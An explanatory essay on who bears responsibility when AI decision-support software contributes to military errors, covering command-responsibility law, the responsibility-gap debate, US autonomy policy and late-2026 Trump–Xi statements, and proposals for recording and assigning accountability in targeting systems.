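*The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (Pfaff, 2020) describes software that some American units in Iraq used to choose the safest routes for convoys, based on reports of attacks and other incidents. The software once recommended a road on which attackers then killed US soldiers. Convoys had earlier stopped using that road because it was one of the most dangerous in the area. With no convoys there, there were no recent attacks to report, so the road looked safe.

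Suppose the road had 12 attacks on 60 convoys before drivers began to avoid it, and then none for three months because nobody used it. Over the same three months, a second road had three attacks on 150 convoys. Software that counts only recent attacks would rank the first road as safer. Software that divides attacks by convoys would show a 2% attack rate for the second road and no rate for the first, because no convoys had used it. The planners would have seen from the missing rate that they had no recent evidence that the first road was safe.

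Several people could be at fault even if none of them knew that the recommendation was wrong. The designers could have asked what happens to the count when traffic stops. Whoever maintained the data could have kept the old danger rating attached to the road. A planner could have asked when a convoy last used it. Pfaff does not report what any of these people knew or had time to do, so the example does not show that any of them was negligent.

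A neural network is a harder case, because people may be unable to find the cause of its mistake even afterwards. But blame usually depends on knowing about a risk, and people can know about a risk without knowing how the failure would happen. A driver who never has the brakes checked is at fault when they fail, whichever part broke. Similarly, an officer who sends a detector to a snowy country can know that nobody has tested it in snow.

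### What the law requires of commanders

Command responsibility is a commander's criminal liability for crimes that subordinates commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, it applies only when the forces are under the commander's effective control and their crimes result from the commander's failure to control them properly. The commander must also have known about the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known". Finally, the commander must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation.

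Article 86 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, sets a narrower test than "should have known". It covers superiors who knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach. In the Čelebići case in 2001, appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a similar test and required that the information had been available to the commander. In the Bemba case in 2009, judges at the International Criminal Court read "should have known" as including a duty to inquire. The difference matters when a warning exists somewhere in a headquarters but never reaches the commander. Courts have not settled whether a report is "available" to a commander if it sits in a system that processes millions of pages a day.

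Both tests require a subordinate to have committed a crime or breach, so neither covers most of the cases that worry Pfaff. Software is not a subordinate in this sense, and an analyst who honestly mistakes a school for a barracks normally has not committed a war crime. Pfaff applies "should have known" to military accountability in general, which covers much more than this criminal rule does. Other rules deal with honest mistakes more directly.

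| Rule | Whom it binds | What matters |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Those who plan or decide on an attack | Whether they did everything feasible to verify the target |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 91 | The state | Whether its forces broke the rules; it may then owe compensation |
| US Uniform Code of Military Justice, Article 92 | Members of the US armed forces | Whether they neglected a duty that they knew, or reasonably should have known, they had |

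The United States has joined neither treaty, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions in attacks. The duty to verify is the most relevant when knowledge is scattered, because it covers what people could have checked as well as what they knew. It also applies to the staff who plan a strike, so investigators need not stop at the commander.

### Pfaff's dilemma

Pfaff sees problems with two standards for holding commanders accountable. If they answer for what they should have known, they may avoid systems they cannot fully understand. If they answer only for what they could have known, people can blame their own failures on the machine's opacity.

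Suppose a commander's staff misidentify 40 of every 1,000 targets, and opaque software misidentifies 20. Investigators can follow the staff's reasoning, and they find that the commander was careless in a quarter of the staff's mistakes. The table compares two rules for the software's mistakes.

| Rule for the software's mistakes | Commander blamed if staff work alone | Commander blamed if they use the software | Safer choice for the commander's career |
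|---|---|---|---|
| The commander answers for all of them | 10 times | 20 times | Staff alone, with twice as many mistakes |
| The commander answers for none of them | 10 times | Never | Software, even if it made 80 mistakes |

Both rules reward the wrong choice, though commanders care about more than their careers. A better rule would hold commanders responsible, whichever method they used, only if they took less care than a reasonable commander would have taken with that tool. If investigators again found carelessness in a quarter of the mistakes, a commander who used the software would be held responsible for five, and the method with fewer mistakes would also be safer for the commander's career.

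To take reasonable care, a commander should know where testers tried the software, how often it failed and which checks it does not make. The commander does not need to know how a neural network weighs pixels. Pfaff notes that commanders already rely on tools whose inner workings they do not understand, because other people calibrate the tools and procedures limit their use.

What someone "could have known" also depends on which point in time investigators examine. A commander may be unable to discover an error in the minute before a strike, but the officials who bought the system could have demanded test results a year earlier. If investigators looked only at the final minute, an armed force could excuse its mistakes by buying software that nobody can inspect. A commander whose superiors supply an untested system in the middle of a war is still in a difficult position, and most of the responsibility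 for the system's unknown faults should then lie with those superiors.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the problem its usual name in a 2004 paper, *The responsibility gap*. He argued that people answer for a machine's behaviour because they can predict and control it. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee, so it may be unfair to hold either responsible. Robert Sparrow applied this reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets in *Killer Robots* (2007). He concluded that it would be unfair to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine. He also held that somebody must be answerable for deaths in war, so he thought using such weapons would be wrong.

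In the 2020 article, Pfaff accepts that a responsibility gap can exist, because unjustified harm can occur even when designers, manufacturers and operators all do their jobs properly. He discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu, who compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. International law makes it a crime to recruit children regardless of how they behave in battle, and Liu would similarly punish anyone who brings onto the battlefield machines that cannot be responsible. Pfaff rejects a ban, partly because states also owe their soldiers every advantage and the least possible risk.

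Critics of the responsibility gap reply that people remain answerable for designing, buying, fielding and using the machine. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* is consistent with this view, since it treats the law of war as binding people, not weapons. A commander who releases an unpredictable weapon in a crowded town is responsible for releasing it, even if nobody could predict which building it would hit. This reply is strong for software such as Maven, because people still choose the targets. Matthias and Sparrow's case for a gap is stronger for a weapon that keeps learning in the field, though someone must still decide to send it there.

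The critics' reply does not cover every death. In the example above, investigators found carelessness in five of the software's 20 mistakes, which leaves 15 that may be nobody's fault. Ordinary weapons cause such accidents too, as when a well-maintained bomb with a good safety record loses its guidance. Pfaff also warns that if people escape blame whenever a machine was involved, they will use machines more and blame them more, until the rules of war rarely apply to anyone. An armed force can reduce that risk by investigating each death before calling it an accident, and by compensating the victims even when it finds nobody at fault.

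### Distributed agency and misplaced blame

A different view is that people and machines share agency, the ability to make choices and act. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, Bode (2025) places this sharing on a spectrum, from ways of working that leave more room for human judgment to ways that leave more to the machine. She argues that agency arises from the relations between people and machines, so studying either alone will miss it.

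Bode's examples are plausible. A person with seconds to authorise a missile has little chance to assess the target, even if the procedure requires human control. But she gives no way to measure where a real headquarters lies on the spectrum. One could show similar staffs the same 100 possible targets and vary only the software's recommendation. If they approved 90 when it recommended a strike and 20 when it did not, the recommendation would have decided about 70 cases. The test would not show whether the software's influence was good.

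Blame may fall on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, an operator can absorb the blame for a system they had little power to control. An analyst with ten seconds to approve a target is easy to blame because the analyst's name is in the log, while the names of the people who set the ten-second limit may not be.

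Bode points out that legal institutions need humans to address, and that the design of AI reflects choices people made. She does not propose to blame machines, and her points support tracing responsibility back to designers and buyers, even if agency is distributed.

Treating a headquarters as one cognitive system helps explain how a false report reached the commander, but it does not follow that the headquarters itself should take the blame. Blame makes sense for someone who can understand an accusation, answer it and act differently because of it. When engineers retrain a model after a mistake, they are repairing it, not punishing it. This fits Giere's view that a system may produce knowledge but only people know things.

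Accountability can also exist without personal knowledge. Under US Navy Regulations, a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship is "absolute", and delegation does not remove it. If a navigation team runs a ship aground while the captain is asleep, the captain still has to answer for how the team was trained and supervised. What the captain knew does matter to the separate question of whether the captain deserves punishment. So even if nobody deserves blame, someone may still have to answer for the harm.

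### Authority written into the software

In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue that software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets by the time a commander is asked for approval, which leaves few options. They propose that commanders make more of their choices in advance. They would translate the commander's intent and the rules of engagement into constraints and weights that govern the software throughout.

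In one model, the software's activity is a mix of components that change at different rates, written A(f), where f is frequency. Long-term aims and policy have low frequencies, and quick reactions to local events have high ones. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each component, and the result is the system's actual behaviour, S(f). For example, weights of 1 at low frequencies and 0.3 at high ones would make the system keep to the plan and react only weakly to sudden events.

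But how fast a behaviour changes has little to do with whether it is lawful. A strike on a hospital could result from a sudden reaction or from a target list that is months old, so no setting of W(f) could reliably prevent it. The proposal therefore depends much more on its explicit constraints, such as a ban on striking any building that the database lists as a hospital. That ban fails if the database is wrong, as it was about the school in Minab. Annett and Giordano report no trials of the proposal.

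Someone also has to turn the commander's instructions into numbers. Suppose software scores each strike by its military value minus a weight times the expected number of civilian deaths. For a target with a value of 30 and three expected deaths, a weight of 5 gives a score of 15 and the software recommends the strike, while a weight of 20 gives a score of −30 and it does not. A commander who said only "avoid civilian casualties" has not chosen a weight, so an engineer may have made that decision without realising it. The legal test of proportionality also requires a judgment about the particular attack, which a fixed weight cannot replace.

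Still, writing constraints in advance helps accountability. The commander and the military lawyer can discuss them without the pressure of a live engagement, and investigators can later see who approved them. Annett and Giordano accept that responsibility then extends to the design of the system as well as to individual decisions. For that to work, the commander has to see how each setting affects sample cases before signing it.

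### US policy and the November 2026 statements

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, most recently reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not fix one level for all weapons or require a person to approve every strike. Annett and Giordano go beyond its wording when they describe it as requiring human involvement whenever AI uses lethal force, but they are right that it leaves the form of that involvement open.

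The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. This definition is still disputed, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). The directive also does not fit software like Maven well, because such software can shape the choice of a target long before anyone selects a weapon.

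Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader statement from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

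Bessent's two phrases set different limits, because many military decisions do not concern major actions. Neither phrase specifies what a person has to know or do to count as involved, and people were also involved in the Minab strike. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

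Congress has considered more specific rules. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability, judgment and skills as the military adopts AI. Neither had passed by late November, according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*.

### Designing for accountability

Designers of a command system can make responsibility easier to trace by deciding in advance who answers for what. Pfaff recommends that designs identify the points where human intervention is necessary, especially where decisions involve both uncertainty and strategic concerns. This is sensible, but designers need more specific points, such as those in the table.

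| Decision | Who answers for it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Fielding a new model | The officer who accepts it | Test results, and the conditions nobody tested |
| Keeping a site's classification | A named data manager | The date of the last check and the evidence |
| Setting constraints and weights | The commander, with legal advice | The order, the settings and their effect on sample cases |
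| Nominating a target | The intelligence officer | What the screen displayed, how old it was and who objected |
| Ordering a strike | The commander or a named delegate | The options, the reasons and the time available |

The record has to show what appeared on each person's screen, not just what the system stored. Otherwise an investigator might conclude that an analyst "had" a warning that was 300 items down a list. Accounts of the *Vincennes* case differ even though computer data survive. In the 2020 article, Pfaff writes that the ship's computer registered the airliner as an F-14 and the crew trusted it. Kahn and colleagues say the reverse, and neither version matches Fogarty's inquiry. A recording of the displays and voice circuits would have left writers less room to disagree about whether the crew or the machine made the mistake.

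Analysts also need authority to halt a strike, on terms that depend on the target. If a missile leaves 90 seconds after approval and an analyst needs four minutes to check an image, the analyst must be able to pause the launch on suspicion alone. A pause is reasonable when the target is a building, because it won't move during the check. A pause could be fatal for a Patriot crew who think a missile is coming at them, so in air defence most of the checking has to happen before the crew go on duty. Commanders have to protect people who pause a strike in good faith and turn out to be wrong, or few will use the authority.

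People who maintain data and models need written duties too. Under Article 92, prosecutors must prove that a service member had a duty and at least should have known of it, so a vague expectation that "someone" will update the database is hard to enforce. A named manager ordered to recheck certain sites every 90 days has a clear duty. The manager also needs enough staff, because 9,000 sites on that schedule would mean 100 checks a day. If the headquarters provides people for only 20, whoever set the staffing is mainly responsible for the missed checks.

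The Pentagon already applies a similar idea to software development. Under rules that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes, and people must review AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rules do not cover targeting decisions, but targeting staff could keep the same kind of record for each nomination. Investigators could then rerun the model version the staff used with the data it had that day.
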